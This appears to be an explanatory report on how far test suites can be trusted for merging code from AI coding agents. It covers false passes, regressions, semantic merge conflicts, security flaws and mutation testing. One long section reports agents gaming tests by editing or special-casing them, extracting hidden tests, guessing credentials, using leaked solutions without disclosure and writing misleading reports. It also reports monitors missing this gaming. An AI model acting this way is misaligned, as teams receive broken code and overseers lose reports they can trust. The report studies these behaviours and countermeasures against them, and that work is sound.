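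VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports estimates of how often tests accept wrong code and reject correct code. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, took 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge whether agents' attempts solved them. The benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong attempts and rejected 24% of the correct ones. If half of all attempts were correct, about one accepted change in ten would be wrong. But the figures depend on the language model's judgement, and Datacurve had a commercial interest in the outcome.

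*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of 2,265 tasks from a related collection called SWE-Gym, used a better method for settling such questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for faulty tests, and the audit counted an error only if running code could demonstrate it. An agent had to show that a test was too strict by writing another fix that followed the issue but failed the test, or that it was too weak by finding an input on which an accepted patch behaved incorrectly. A company could apply the same rule to its own test suite.

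In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and declined to average these rates. Some rates are shares of accepted patches, others are shares of tasks, and others come from samples that the researchers chose because they looked suspicious. They also warn that stronger tests can reject valid alternatives. In one study they cite, the code in 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developer's version.

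For a team deciding whether to merge automatically, a wrong change that passes its tests is a much more serious error than a correct change that fails them. The wrong change ends up in the main branch, while the failed one wastes the agent's time and perhaps a developer's.

### What happens over many changes?

An agent that merges its own work also has to build on it, which single-task benchmarks don't test. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task starts from an old version of the code and targets a version that the developers reached, on average, 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of edits) later.

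Two agents work towards the later version in up to 20 rounds. In each round, the architect agent reads the list of failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and the programmer agent changes the code to meet them. A separate system then runs the tests. The next round starts from the programmer's code, including any mistakes.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models and counted regressions, meaning tests that used to pass and now fail. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided them in more than half, and the Opus series also had the best overall scores. Small risks add up quickly over this many rounds. A model with an independent 3.4% chance of causing a regression in each round would have a 50% chance of completing 20 rounds without one, and at 6.7% it would have a 25% chance.

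The tests caught every one of these regressions, so they aren't false passes, and a required check would have blocked the merge. The benchmark also probably exaggerates how often real coding agents would submit such a change, because it doesn't let either agent run tests, which real agents do constantly. But an agent that breaks tested behaviour this often presumably breaks some untested behaviour too, and no check would stop that.

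The study also partly supports the maintainers who rejected working code for its quality. On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models beat the human developers on a checker of surface style, but all 20 did worse than the developers on a maintainability index, which penalises tangled logic. Chen and colleagues don't show that the tangled code caused the regressions. They found that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the models, but they suspect this is because the harder requirements came last.

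Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, with the largest gains among those released in 2026, so the March figures may already be too pessimistic. The decline over successive changes has also appeared elsewhere. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites work by Deng and colleagues in which agents built on their own code through a chain of 98 milestones, and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. A company that tests unattended merging on an agent's first few changes may therefore overestimate the quality of later ones.

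## Which kinds of failure do tests miss?

A test can miss a fault because of its input, its setting or its expected output. It can also miss one because it ran on different code from what ends up on the main branch. When two changes merge at about the same time, the main branch may contain a combination that neither author has run. Sorting missed failures by cause helps show where more tests would be useful.

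### Wrong and missing expectations

A wrong specification leads to a wrong test. Suppose an American bookkeeper enters invoices for the British account in the earlier example. She types "03/04/2026" to mean 4 March, but the agent's fix turns it into 3 April. The bug report didn't specify who types the dates, so the agent used the account's country to choose the date format in both the code and the test. The test passes because it checks only that the code follows the agent's reading of the report.

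A specification can also leave out a requirement. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) gives the example of an agent that replaces an explicit validation rule with a general helper function, which happens to accept an empty value. If nobody wrote down that the field can't be empty, there is probably no test for it. Amplifying, which benchmarks the choices that coding agents make, found that agents also make security decisions that nobody requests or reviews, such as which hash function to use and whether to slow down logins. Over 12 sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 met 84.7% of the main security requirements and GPT-5.4 met 83.3%. The web framework mattered more than the agent. Scores were 92–96% with FastAPI and 73–75% with Next.js, perhaps because the two differ in what they secure by default.

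More tests help with such failures only if someone first decides what the right answer is. If the agent writes another hundred tests for the date fix, they will probably all be based on the same interpretation of the bug report.

### A setting tidier than production

Simulated services tend to be more reliable than real ones. Hall describes an agent that adds a retry to a payment call without an idempotency key, a label that lets the bank recognise a repeated request. If the bank takes a payment but its reply gets lost, the code sends the request again and the customer pays twice. The stub in the test suite always replies the first time, so the retry never runs. A programmer could easily make the stub drop a reply, but would have to anticipate that failure.

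Test data are also tidier than real data, as the old accounts without a country showed. Dates like "03/04/26", imported from customers' old spreadsheets, could cause the same problem if the new date function rejects two-digit years and the company's programmers always type the year in full in tests. Testing with a sample of real records, with personal details removed, would expose both problems, but not a value that first appears after the sample is taken.

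Timing faults may almost never occur until traffic grows. Suppose the invoicing program numbers each new invoice by adding one to the highest existing number. If two requests arrive together, they may both read 1041 and both create invoice 1042. Programmers call this a race condition, and a test that saves invoices one after another will never produce it. Suppose 2 milliseconds pass between reading the old number and saving the new one. If new invoices arrive at random, averaging one a minute, the chance that another request arrives within that gap is about 0.003%. At 50 a second at the end of the month, it is nearly 10%. Hall notes that a race condition in Amazon's automated management of internet addresses set off the large outage of October 2025, and that the published cause was not AI-written code.

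Other faults appear only at production scale. Hall mentions a slow database query that passes because the tests replace the database with a stub, and a migration (a change to a database's structure) that passes locally but locks a table under real load. Suppose the date fix comes with a migration that rewrites every stored invoice at 50,000 a second. It finishes almost instantly on the dozen invoices in the test database but takes more than 13 minutes on 40 million real ones. If the database locks the table during that time, nobody can save an invoice.

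### Configuration and permissions

The test environment has its own passwords, permissions and servers, so a passing suite gives little information about those in production. If the invoicing program lacks permission to read account settings in production, the date fix fails immediately and someone will probably notice. Excessive permission is harder to spot because everything works. If an agent gives the program access to all the company's stored files rather than just the invoices, every test still passes.

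Many companies now keep such settings in files, an approach known as infrastructure as code. The files describe servers, networks and permissions, and a tool such as Terraform creates or changes the real ones to match. Merging and applying a small edit can therefore open a network path or delete a database. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 infrastructure-as-code pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. They used language models to label what most of the changes did and checked samples by hand.

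When agents added resources to existing infrastructure, 24.1% of their pull requests broadened permissions. About a quarter of their migrations to another platform or tool, and about a quarter of their removals, might have destroyed a database or other data store. Barrak and colleagues call the figures on destruction tentative because their main validation sample contained only three such cases. Neither result is an error rate, since new resources often need new permissions and people sometimes want to delete a database. But a mistake in one of these changes could do a lot of damage, and an ordinary test suite would probably pass despite it.

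The separation between test and production can be faulty. According to Hall, the coding platform Replit acknowledged in 2025 that its agent had deleted data from a user's application database, when the platform didn't sufficiently separate development data from production data. Tests of the agent's code would not have revealed this inadequate separation.

### Two changes that pass separately and fail together

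Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example involving a shop's prices. Two agents start from a program that reads and writes prices directly in a database. One adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price after the first lookup so that the next lookup is faster. The other adds a way to update many prices at once. In slightly adapted form:

```python
# Change A: keep a copy of each price after looking it up
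cache = {}

def get_price(item):
    if item not in cache:
        cache[item] = db[item]
    return cache[item]

def update_price(item, price):
    db[item] = price
    cache.pop(item, None)        # discard the old copy

# Change B: update many prices at once
def bulk_update(prices):
    db.update(prices)            # leaves old copies in the cache
```

Both changes are correct on their own. Change A discards the cached price whenever `update_price` runs, which was the only way to change a price when the agent wrote Change A. Change B adds a bulk update that writes to the database, which was then the only place that held prices. After both merge, a bulk update leaves old prices in the cache, and customers continue to see them.

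Git, the program that combines the changes, finds no conflict because they edit different lines. A merge queue goes further and runs the tests of both changes on the combined code. Suppose each agent wrote a sensible test:

```python
def test_a():                    # came with change A
    db["pen"] = 100
    assert get_price("pen") == 100
    update_price("pen", 80)
    assert get_price("pen") == 80

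def test_b():                    # came with change B
    bulk_update({"ink": 80})
    assert get_price("ink") == 80

def test_both():                 # nobody wrote this one
    db["pad"] = 100
    get_price("pad")             # puts 100 in the cache
    bulk_update({"pad": 80})
    assert get_price("pad") == 80    # fails: the result is 100
```

The first test passes on the combined code because `update_price` still clears the cache. The second passes because nothing has looked up the price of ink before, so `get_price` has to read the database. The queue merges both changes. Only the third test looks up a price, changes it in bulk and looks it up again. Neither agent had a reason to write that test, because the one that built the cache didn't know about bulk updates and the other didn't know about the cache.

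The queue does catch interactions that break the program, such as the renamed country setting in the earlier example. In *CooperBench* (2026), one agent's rewrite of a class overwrote functions that another agent had added. Git reported no conflict, but the program crashed when it tried to import one of the missing functions. Almost any test that runs the affected code exposes this kind of failure. The queue misses the price fault because the code runs without crashing but returns an old price.

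*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of merge conflict: textual, where Git can't combine the edits; build, where the combined program doesn't compile; and semantic, where it compiles but behaves wrongly. Most of the large conflict counts cover only textual conflicts, which are the easiest to detect and the least dangerous because they stop the merge.

Agents have opportunities to interfere with each other. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) cites earlier work in which 79.4% of agent pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's. Agents working in parallel can still conflict when they edit different files. In a sample of 167 textual conflicts, 79 were between pull requests that had edited no file in common. Their branches had started from different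 versions of the code, and the conflicts came from those earlier differences. Git's check for textual conflicts took a median of 0.02 seconds, so Subramanian and colleagues recommend running it on every pair when the code is available locally. Checking for semantic conflicts is much harder, because twenty open pull requests make 190 pairs, and somebody would have to think of a useful test for each pair that might interact.

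Nobody has a good estimate of how often semantic conflicts occur. Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs of related pull requests from Django, had agents do both tasks separately, and combined the results. They counted a failure only if a test passed with each change alone and failed with both. This happened in one of 834 runs. But the tasks came from pull requests that people had reviewed and merged, so the original developers may already have removed any incompatibility. When the researchers deliberately changed a function that the other agent's task depended on, 105 of 108 runs failed. They say this figure doesn't indicate how common such failures are in practice. Both figures also leave out faults that the tests didn't detect, like the outdated prices.

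*CodeCRDT* (2025) gives an unreliable estimate of how often semantic conflicts occur when several agents write code at once. It reports a rate of about 5–10%, based on manual inspection of 60 runs, but also reports rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5–10%.

Telling an agent what has changed may work better than testing every combination. In the deliberately broken Django tasks, a short message describing the other change prevented the failure in 89 of the 108 runs. The message was complete and accurate, though, because the researchers had made the change themselves. An agent's summary of its own unfinished work would probably be less useful.

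### Security holes in working code

Functional tests usually check that permitted requests work, so they can miss security holes, which often let through requests that the program should refuse. For example, the home-automation program Home Assistant once let anyone on the network read its error log, which could contain sensitive data, without logging in. A test that only checked whether the log could be retrieved would have passed. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes this case, which comes from the SusVibes benchmark.

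SusVibes measures how often an agent's working code is also secure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 186 features from open-source Python projects. Each feature had once contained a vulnerability that a human developer introduced and someone later fixed. They removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again, without telling the agent about the vulnerability. They then ran one set of tests to check that the code worked and another to check for the old vulnerability. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

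In one task, the agent rewrote Django's password check. Its version correctly refused accounts without a usable password but did so immediately, whereas the secure version performs a dummy check so that every refusal takes about the same time. An attacker could measure the difference and work out which usernames exist. Both versions return the same answers, so a test that compares only answers can't detect the problem.

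Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, runs an extended version of SusVibes on newer models. The table combines results from Zhao and colleagues (first row), Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (next two rows), and Compagna's two September 2026 reports, the second of which is *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
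|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The newest models write clearly more secure code, but more than half of their working solutions still contained the vulnerability. Functional test scores also predict security poorly. Cursor did equally well on the functional tests with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but its code was secure more than twice as often with GPT-5.5.

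The exact scores are less certain than they look. As on SWE-bench, some models remember the published fixes, and Endor Labs tries to exclude those solutions. Doing so lowered Opus 5's security score from 46.4% to 32.4%, so the scores depend heavily on how well the company identifies memorised fixes. Endor Labs also re-evaluated earlier scores after finding memorised fixes and scoring errors. Compagna's second report gives Fable 5.1's security score as 36.9% rather than 37.4%.

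More importantly, these percentages don't apply to ordinary pull requests. In every benchmark task, a human developer had got the security wrong, and most changes, including the date fix, offer far fewer chances to do so. The benchmark shows that on security-sensitive work, functional tests do very little to separate safe code from unsafe code. Haynes (2026), also writing for Endor Labs, reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that Fable 5.1 produced secure fixes for about $10 each, but finding them among the insecure ones would have taken roughly $7,800 of human review, because someone would have had to read every patch.

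Adding a security warning to the request helps only a little on SusVibes. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of vulnerability to avoid, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked fell slightly. When they asked the agent to identify the risks itself, the share that were both working and secure rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

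Written requirements may help more when programs are built from scratch. In BaxBench, another benchmark, the task is to write the server side of a web application, which is then run through functional tests and attacked with real exploits. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) found that agents given a set of security requirements produced programs about as secure as those from agents given a reminder tailored to the benchmark's own tests. That comparison used only 28 scenarios per run, while the full benchmark has 392 tasks.

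Agents leave security flaws in working code partly because they stop too early. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks where both wrote working code. The smaller model was less than half as likely to plan and test for the hidden security requirement, and tended to stop once the functional tests passed. The difference in how often the two models implemented a relevant protection correlated fairly strongly with the difference in security (0.65), but the difference in how often they tested security correlated only weakly with it (0.19). An agent that writes some security tests may therefore still produce unsafe code.

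### Code that works but costs more later

Tests miss duplicated or tangled code as long as it produces the right output. Suppose an agent fixes the dates on invoices but writes a second date function for payment reminders instead of reusing the first, and both work. A year later, another agent adds support for Canadian dates to the invoice function and doesn't find the other one. The tests for the invoice function pass, but Canadian customers get reminders with the wrong date.

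This is one reason to take the maintainers' complaints about code quality seriously, even when the rejected change worked. Automated tools can flag copied code and very long functions before the merge, but they can't reliably judge whether a design will suit future changes. Counts of duplicated and reworked code after the merge give better evidence of how much this matters.

### Which of these would more tests catch?

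| Type of failure | What could catch it before the merge | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing specification | Examples of correct behaviour from someone other than the coding agent | Needs that nobody mentioned |
| Inaccurate simulated service | Comparisons with the live service, and deliberate failures | Later changes by the vendor |
| Unusual real data | A sample of production records | Values that haven't occurred yet |
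| Conflict between two changes | Tests that use both changes together | Interactions that nobody considered |
| Timing | Deterministic simulation | Delays and crashes that the simulator can't produce |
| Load | Load tests on a database of production size | Unexpected patterns of traffic |
| Configuration and permissions | Automatic checks of the configuration files | Settings that exist only in production |
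| Security | Simulated attacks and tests for known weaknesses | New kinds of attack |
| Duplication and complexity | Code-quality tools and review | Poor designs that look tidy |

The company would probably gain most from tests for unusual data and load, because it already has the records and knows roughly how much traffic to expect. Configuration checks are also easy to add. Barrak and colleagues suggest that a single automatic check would catch most of the questionable settings they found. Specification errors and conflicts between changes are harder to test for, because the company first has to work out what to test.

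Tests run before the merge can't catch failures that depend on later events, such as the bank changing its service next month. They also can't fully reproduce settings and traffic that exist only in production. To catch these failures, the company has to watch the new code in production, preferably through a staged rollout.

### Do agents fail differently from people?

All of these failures are older than coding agents. Human developers first introduced the SusVibes vulnerabilities, and race conditions have troubled programmers for decades.

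Barrak and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of agents and humans, though for a narrow class of problems. They matched 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repository, no more than 90 days apart, and looked for six questionable patterns in Terraform files, such as oversized servers or logs kept forever. Agents introduced at least one pattern in 10.4% of their pull requests, and humans in 10.3%. By far the most common was failing to store Terraform's record of existing resources in a shared location. Not all of these were mistakes, since in a quarter of the confirmed cases the repository contained a reason for the choice. Undetected agent use in the "human" group could have hidden a difference.

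The same study also found no clear difference between agents and people in how often they made riskier changes. Agents working through developers' accounts broadened permissions in 14.2% of pull requests, compared with 9.8% for people, but the difference could be due to chance. If anything, people made potentially destructive changes more often.

The agents' monthly infrastructure pull requests rose from fewer than 100 before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, and the typical one was about four times as large as a person's. Even if agents make no more mistakes per change than people, a company that merges ten times as many changes can expect about ten times as many missed faults unless its tests improve.

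Ten copies of a model working on separate tasks may also be more likely to make the same mistake than ten programmers, whose habits and knowledge differ somewhat. A programmer may remember from a conversation that a colleague is adding a cache, but an agent has information about other agents' work only if it is provided.

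## Can an agent get a passing result without a correct change?

An agent can make its checks pass and leave the bug in place, either by gaming the tests or by writing tests that repeat its own misunderstanding. People do both too, but a programmer who deletes a failing test gains little, since someone on the team will have to deal with the bug later. Agents differ because developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. For coding, the tasks come from real repositories and the reward is a passing test suite, as Gui notes in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). A shortcut that makes the tests pass earns the same reward as a correct fix. The company that uses the agent then tells it to keep working until CI passes, and often lets it write some of the tests.

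Training can reward shortcuts by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives an example from outside coding. Some tasks that trained the model to operate a computer opened on a login screen but supplied no password, and the model earned rewards for guessing one. In a later test on different computer tasks, it tried to guess credentials every time. Earlier Claude models did too, so the habit may predate this training run.

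### Gaming the test or misreading the task?

Suppose the agent can't get the date fix to work, and the invoice still comes out as due on 4 March instead of 3 April. It could pass the test by changing it to expect 4 March, or by adding a line of code that returns 3 April only for the exact text in the test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls the first "test-oracle tampering" and the second "visible-test overfitting". It also lists interfering with the system that runs the tests.

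Even an agent that is trying to do what the company wants, and not to game the test, might pass with an incorrect change. This happened with the American bookkeeper's invoice, where the code and the test shared one wrong assumption.

A locked test file would stop the agent from replacing 3 April with 4 March, but it wouldn't fix a test that was wrong when the agent wrote it. A company therefore needs to know which problem it has, and it often can't tell from the test results alone. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which evaluates agents on both visible and hidden tests, warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't in itself evidence of gaming the tests, since an honest but incomplete solution does the same.

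Edits to test files are easier to detect. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every such edit as reward hacking (gaming a measure of success), even if the final code is correct, but doesn't count reading the tests. That rule works in an experiment whose instructions forbid edits to tests, but in a real repository some are necessary. If an old test requires 4 March for a British account, the date fix has to change that test. CI can report that a test changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change was justified.

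### How often do agents game their tests?

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong, as if the date test required 5 April instead of 3 April. In the "conflicting" version, the original requirement stays and a contradictory one is added, so the same invoice must be due on both dates. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered tests that passed with the developers' fix or with no fix. The agents could edit the tests, but the researchers told them not to, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

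GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The 54% is the clearest evidence of gaming, because no reading of a task allows two contradictory answers, such as two due dates. When only one value was altered, an agent might honestly have taken the test as the better guide to what users want, even though its instructions said otherwise. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned a special answer.

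These rates don't apply to ordinary tasks, most of which an agent can pass without cheating. They are more relevant when an agent gets stuck, which is when automatic retries begin. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across models from 80% to 83% on unaltered SWE-bench tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the conflicting tasks.

Even someone who reads an agent's full transcript may not notice that it gamed the tests. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for gaming in transcripts of passing attempts. The models caught 86–89% of cases on the LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files. In one case, the task was to stop Django using outdated option names for MySQL databases, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified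 it as backward compatibility, and the monitoring model accepted that explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

Later Claude models cheated somewhat less often on impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

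Cheating can badly distort measurements on tasks that are difficult but possible. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a disallowed strategy. In some runs, for example, the model extracted information about the hidden tests.

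| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Sol's detected rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. A required check works like the last row of the table, because it records every undetected cheat as a pass.

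Some of this cheating doesn't produce false passes, because an agent that copies the developers' published fix usually ends up with correct code. But its score overstates how well it will handle a company's new bug, which has no published fix to copy. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8's score on the SWE-bench Multilingual coding benchmark fell from 91.16% to 82.03% under stricter test conditions, and attributed such gaps to models finding known fixes. Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a coding agent, though it also reported that its own model had the largest gap in the study on SWE-bench Pro.

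Agents look for leaked answers even when there are none. Gui removed every way to get the answers to a set of unfamiliar problems without solving them, and nearly every model still tried to recover them, mostly on the hardest problems. Zhong and colleagues had found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Gui's agents could solve the easy problems, while in *ImpossibleBench* even the easy tasks had a test that no correct code could pass. Poolside, which develops coding models, reported a more reassuring result in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). All four benchmarks it used let agents find answers, either in leaked repository history or by searching the web. Poolside removed the leaked history and found no significant reward hacking when it reviewed its own two models' runs. However, it was looking for particular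 strategies and could have missed others.

Most figures for how often agents take shortcuts are incomplete because they miss some kinds of shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a solution and a set of held-out tests where an agent can find them, then records whether the agent opens them. Every recorded case is real, but the method misses all other shortcuts, so the paper reports its rates as lower bounds.

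### What do the model developers report?

Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 tried to cheat during training and how often it succeeded. Another Claude model checked for episodes in which the model being trained sought answers, reference solutions or hidden tests outside the task materials. On a large group of coding tasks, cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were much more common. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, the monitoring model flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. The low success rate therefore depends partly on how well Anthropic protected the answers, and a company's repository may be much less well protected.

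An agent may not disclose a shortcut in its pull request description. Anthropic gave Claude models coding tasks with the solution left in the test environment, such as in a newer copy of the package. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote misleading final reports four times as often as Astra on coding tasks chosen to tempt models into doing so, for example by claiming to have run checks they hadn't run. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model and simulated the results of the models' actions. Its monitor flagged lower-severity misconduct in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. Reward hacking was among the categories that fell, but the card doesn't give a separate rate for it. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning,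 and OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor detecting less of Astra's misconduct.

Two outside comparisons, neither limited to coding, show large differences between developers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, measured cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan over 25 scenarios, which range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The same model's results can evidently differ considerably between tests, so a company should measure cheating on its own tasks before relying on either ranking.

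### Giving the agent another way to finish

The easiest countermeasure is to change the instructions. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to pass all the tests without modifying them, it cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. When they told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, the rate fell to 1%. But OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33% with the stricter wording, and GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell only from 66% to 54%.

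Giving the agent a formal way to hand the task back to a person worked better on those tasks. Zhong and colleagues let it end the run by submitting a short message asking for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. At the invoicing company, an agent that meets an old test that requires 4 March could report the contradiction and leave the pull request open. This takes some developer time, and it can't help with a misunderstanding the agent hasn't noticed.

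### Keeping the tests out of reach

A company can also stop the agent from changing existing tests. The agent may add new ones, but CI restores the old test files from the main branch before running the suite. In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues similarly reversed any test edits before scoring. This was particularly effective against Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests. Restoring the files doesn't stop an agent from writing code that recognises a test. It also blocks justified edits, so the company needs someone else to update the tests when the intended behaviour changes. The files that determine which tests CI runs need the same protection, as do the branch protection rules if the agent's credentials could change them.

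Hiding the tests, as StrongDM often does with its scenarios, is a stronger safeguard because the agent can't tailor its code to a test it never sees. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) calculates separate pass rates for visible and hidden tests, and a company could do the same. If a change passes all 40 visible tests but only 12 of 20 hidden ones, the visible results greatly overstate how well it works. That gap is a reason to reject the change, whether the agent gamed the tests or made an honest mistake.

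Hidden tests should be on a machine that the agent can't reach, and the agent shouldn't receive detailed results. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about hidden tests when METR tested it, and some of Gui's agents searched the whole file system for them. Hidden tests can also be wrong. If the same agent wrote them in an earlier session, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

### Having someone else write the tests

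To keep the code and its tests from sharing a misunderstanding, the company can ask someone else to write the tests from the bug report. That person decides what the program should do in several cases without seeing the agent's code, and CI then runs the tests on the change. An employee who knows that some British clients have American bookkeepers might include one of their invoices and discover that the bug report never specified whose date format to use. A second agent that reads only the bug report will probably make the same assumption as the first. It would be more likely to avoid that mistake if it had the original customer's complaint or a few real invoices whose dates someone has confirmed.

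Agents also have difficulty writing tests from a description. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave them detailed program specifications and measured how many deliberately introduced faults their tests detected. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught 25.5%. With the developers' ordinary documentation, which was often brief and incomplete, that fell to 4.0%. In one task, the program had to handle more than one input file. Claude Opus tested it with two files and found the fault, while Sol only ever used one and missed it. Access to a working copy of the program hardly helped, so uncertainty about the correct outputs doesn't explain the low scores. A bug report usually contains less detail than either kind of document, so tests written separately from the fix may be independent but quite weak.

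### How can a company tell whether its tests are any good?

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the suite on every copy. If at least one test fails, the suite has detected (or "killed") the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and someone can look at it to see what the tests missed. *MIST-RL* (2026) contrasts this with line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, which doesn't guarantee that any test checks the results.

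Suppose the agent's date function looks like this:

```python
def parse_date(text, country):
    first, second, year = [int(part) for part in text.split("/")]
    if country == "GB":
        day = first
        month = second
    else:
        month = first
        day = second
    return date(year, month, day)
```

The only test for this function requires 3 April 2026 for a British account and the text "03/04/2026". A tool produces ten mutants:

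| Change to the function | Result of the test | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| `==` becomes `!=` | 4 March | Yes |
| "GB" becomes "UK" | 4 March | Yes |
| The condition is always false | 4 March | Yes |
| The condition is always true | 3 April | No |
| British branch swaps day and month | 4 March | Yes |
| Other branch swaps day and month | 3 April | No |
| Adds one to the year | 3 April 2027 | Yes |
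| Splits the text at "-" | Crash | Yes |
| Last line swaps month and day | 4 March | Yes |
| British branch sets the month before the day | 3 April | No difference to detect |

The last mutant is equivalent, meaning that it behaves exactly like the original, so no test could detect it. *AgentAssay* (2026), which adapts the method to test AI agents, identifies such mutants separately. The usual score leaves them out:

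mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 7 / (10 − 1) ≈ 78%

Both survivors would give American customers the wrong date, so the company can detect them by adding a test that requires 4 March for an American account. This raises the score to 100%.

The score needs some care to interpret. Five of the seven mutants that the original test detected produce the same wrong date, so they are hardly five independent pieces of evidence. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) lists this dependence and equivalent mutants among the method's known limitations. Finding the equivalent mutants in a large program can take a lot of work. The method also relies on the assumption that tests which catch small faults will catch most complicated ones. This is doubtful for faults such as the outdated prices in the cache, where two correct changes interact.

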